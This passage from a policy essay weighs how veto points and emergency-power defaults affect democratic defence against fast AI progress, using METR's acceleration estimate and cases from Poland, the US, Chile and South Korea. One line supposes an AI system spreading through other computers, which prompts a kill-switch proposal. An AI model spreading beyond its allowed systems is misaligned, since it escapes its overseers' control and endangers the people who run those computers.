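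METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure, a version of an index that combines many benchmarks, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Given other uncertainties, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)).

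These rates turn a delay in passing a law into a larger amount of AI progress:

| Time taken to pass a law | At 1.3 times the old rate | At 1.9 times | At 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 months' progress | 11 months' | 18 months' |
| 2 years | 2.6 years' progress | 3.8 years' | 6 years' |

A veto can realistically delay defensive legislation by two years. California legislators introduced their first major AI safety bill in February 2024. The governor vetoed it, and a milder successor took effect in January 2026. In Congress, the new Democratic majorities will face Trump's veto until his term ends in January 2029.

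Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A higher score on such tasks doesn't automatically give anyone more power, because armies and ministries adopt new systems slowly. The two-year column also assumes a steady rate. METR's staff found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so the table could understate the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts AI that can fully drive its own improvement less than a year away.

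METR's staff also guessed, with much uncertainty, that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Legislators could use AI too, but it may not help them agree any faster. In 2026, Congress already had several draft bills but lacked agreement.

Legislators also know less than the companies do. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it means Congress has to judge the speed of AI progress from a summary by an organization whose access depended on the company's consent.

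### Poland after 2023

Someone who has captured a veto point can use it to block attempts to reverse their gains. Poland's opposition parties, led by Donald Tusk, won a parliamentary majority in October 2023 after promising to repair the courts that Law and Justice (PiS) had brought under its influence. They held 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house. Overriding a presidential veto takes 276 votes, so they needed the signature of President Duda, who had signed most of the laws they wanted to undo.

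In 2024 parliament passed a bill to restore judges' role in choosing members of the National Council of the Judiciary. Duda sent it to the Constitutional Tribunal instead of signing it. He also sent the Tribunal bills to reform the Tribunal itself, which meant that judges appointed by PiS could rule on a plan to remove some of them. Tusk's allies hoped for a friendlier president in 2025, but Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, narrowly won the election and then vetoed bills far more often than Duda had.

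The government got round some of these obstacles. In December 2023 Duda vetoed a spending bill that included money for the public broadcasters, which PiS had turned into party outlets. Four days later the culture minister put the broadcasters into liquidation under company law, which allowed them to keep operating under new managers. In January 2024 the justice minister removed the national prosecutor. A law passed under PiS required the president's consent to dismiss him, but the minister said the prosecutor's appointment had been invalid. Critics of PiS disagreed about whether such steps restored the rule of law or damaged it further.

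Duda and Nawrocki were using lawful powers, and Nawrocki had just won a national election. A voter who distrusted Tusk could see their vetoes as the restraint a constitution should provide. The order of events made the vetoes unfair, since the presidency had barely slowed PiS's capture of the courts.

This kind of capture weakens as members' terms end. Judges on Poland's Tribunal serve nine years, so those PiS appointed in its first years were due to leave in the mid-2020s. A country that keeps holding fair elections can tolerate that wait, but nine years would be very long if the captured body controlled the rules for automated weapons. Hungary's new government avoided such a wait in 2026 because it had a majority large enough to change the constitution.

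### Does deadlock invite leaders to act alone?

The Polish liquidations look like a mild example of what people have long feared from divided power. In *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990), the political scientist Juan Linz argued that presidential systems are prone to dangerous conflicts between the president and the legislature. Voters elect both, so each can claim to speak for the people, and no democratic principle settles which is right. Fixed terms make it hard to replace a president who has lost support. A frustrated president may then bypass the legislature, or the army may intervene.

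Critics replied that the record doesn't support the part about deadlock. José Antonio Cheibub, in *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007), found that democracy was no more likely to collapse under presidents without a legislative majority than under presidents with one. Like other critics, he blames the poor record of presidential systems mainly on their countries' history of military rule. Presidents often build coalitions, as prime ministers do. If Cheibub is right, fear of deadlock is a weak reason to remove veto points.

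But a leader can act alone without ending democracy. In February 2019, after Congress refused most of the money Trump wanted for a border wall, he declared a national emergency and redirected military funds to build it. Studies of democratic breakdown would not count this episode, though it moved some control over spending from Congress to the president.

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the yearly risk of starting to decline is normally about 2 percent, as in Boese and colleagues' data, a 75 percent increase would bring it to about 3.5 percent.

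Their finding shows that emergencies are dangerous times, but not that deadlock causes emergencies. Wars and economic crises can lead to both a declaration of emergency and democratic decline, and a leader who already wants more power has a reason to declare one. Hungary's grants of decree powers during the pandemic suggest that a legislature that gives in too easily can be as much of a problem as one that refuses to act.

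American AI policy fits a weaker version of Linz's argument. On September 29, 2026, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might fail even to introduce a joint bill before the election. The same day, Trump said that he and the leaders of AI companies had signed an accord that would include internal and external reviews of the technology (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Such an accord needs no vote in Congress, and a president can drop it or apply it unevenly.

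A president who wants to keep his discretion can benefit from deadlock and use his veto to prolong it, whereas Linz imagined a president frustrated by the legislature. Trump had opposed new legislation himself, and two weeks earlier he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

### Which limits on majorities protect democracy?

Removing veto points at random would speed up defence and seizure alike. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) offer a way to choose which veto points to keep, based on whom each one protects. A bill of rights protects individuals, federalism protects local majorities, and a filibuster protects the minority in a legislature. Other rules protect groups that are already powerful, such as armies and monarchies.

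One proposal is to put individual liberties and the democratic process beyond the reach of majorities, and to let majorities decide most other things. In Thailand, senators appointed by the former military government stopped the Move Forward Party from taking office in 2023, although it and its allies had won 312 of the 500 elected seats. In Chile, the outgoing dictatorship set up appointed senators as veto players to protect itself, and they gave conservatives control of the Senate in the 1990s against the voters' choice. Chile did not abolish their seats until a reform in 2005.

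By this standard, a court that protects elections is worth keeping even when it is slow. The US Senate filibuster is harder to defend, since it lets 41 senators stop almost any new limit on military AI. But in 2026 it also stood in the way of a party-line bill to override state AI laws. The filibuster is not always needed to protect the states, since a willing majority can do so, as the Senate did the year before by a vote of 99 to 1.

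The distinction between rights and ordinary policy becomes less clear when technology changes what a policy does. An army's purchase of robots seems like ordinary policy for the current majority to decide. But if the robots would obey a president who refused to leave office, the purchase also affects whether the next majority can take power. Levitsky and Ziblatt's principle would then justify a special limit on who may command such robots, though not a minority veto over the whole defence budget.

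### Rules that slow seizure more than defence

A constitution can make it easier to limit power than to extend it. The most useful tool for this may be the *default*, which is what happens if the veto players fail to agree.

In the example above, drift raised the executive's power to 60, and the executive then vetoed any reduction. Suppose instead that its authority to use AI for enforcement expires every year, and that its power falls back to 30 unless all three players agree on a renewal. The court will accept no more than 40. The players and their preferences are the same as before, but the executive now needs the other two to agree if it is to keep what it gained.

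American emergency law has the opposite default. The president can renew a national emergency each year without a vote. Congress could originally end one without his signature, but the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now has to pass a resolution that he can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's border emergency, the Senate by 59 to 41, but he vetoed the resolution and they could not override him. If the emergency had needed their approval to continue, the same votes would have ended it. South Korea's rule was better in this respect because a majority of the National Assembly could end martial law and President Yoon could not veto its decision.

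The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter rule in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A president could act alone for a week or two after an attack. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency powers for about two months, but the next two months would require 60 percent, the following two 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. South Africa has a simpler version, in which the first extension requires a majority and later ones 60 percent.

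If only the ruling party's members vote for each extension, Ackerman's rule would produce these limits:

| Ruling party's share of seats | How long its votes alone can extend the emergency |
|---|---|
| 55% | 2 months |
| 67% | 4 months |
| 75% | 6 months |
| 90% | Indefinitely |

The rule gives a government fast access to emergency powers but makes them hard to keep without the opposition's support. It would not have stopped the most dominant parties. Fidesz held about two-thirds of the seats in Hungary, so it would have lacked the votes to extend emergency powers beyond four months, but it could have amended the constitution to remove the rule. In El Salvador, President Bukele's party won 54 of the 60 seats in 2024, and the legislature has renewed his state of emergency month after month.

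Renewal can become a habit in healthier systems too. Congress put an expiry date on Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants and sweeps in some Americans' messages. It renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and in 2024 it also widened the range of companies required to help. The deadlines led to debates that probably wouldn't have happened otherwise, but they did not shrink the programme much.

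Similar rules could apply to defences against AI. The kill-switch bill that stalled in 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down models. Officials might need to use that power within hours if an AI system were spreading through other computers. But a president could also use it to disable a model that refused unlawful orders, or to punish a company that had criticized him. The law could let officials order a shutdown at once but make the order lapse after two weeks unless a court confirmed it, so that a mistaken shutdown, though expensive, would be temporary.

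Requiring Ackerman's rising majorities to continue the shutdown of a dangerous AI system would be riskier than requiring a court's approval and a simple majority. At the 80 percent stage, just over a fifth of the legislature could end the emergency, and a company that wanted its model back might find that many allies. Rising majorities make more sense for powers to detain people, close institutions or deploy forces at home, where ending an emergency too early is usually less dangerous than letting it run too long.
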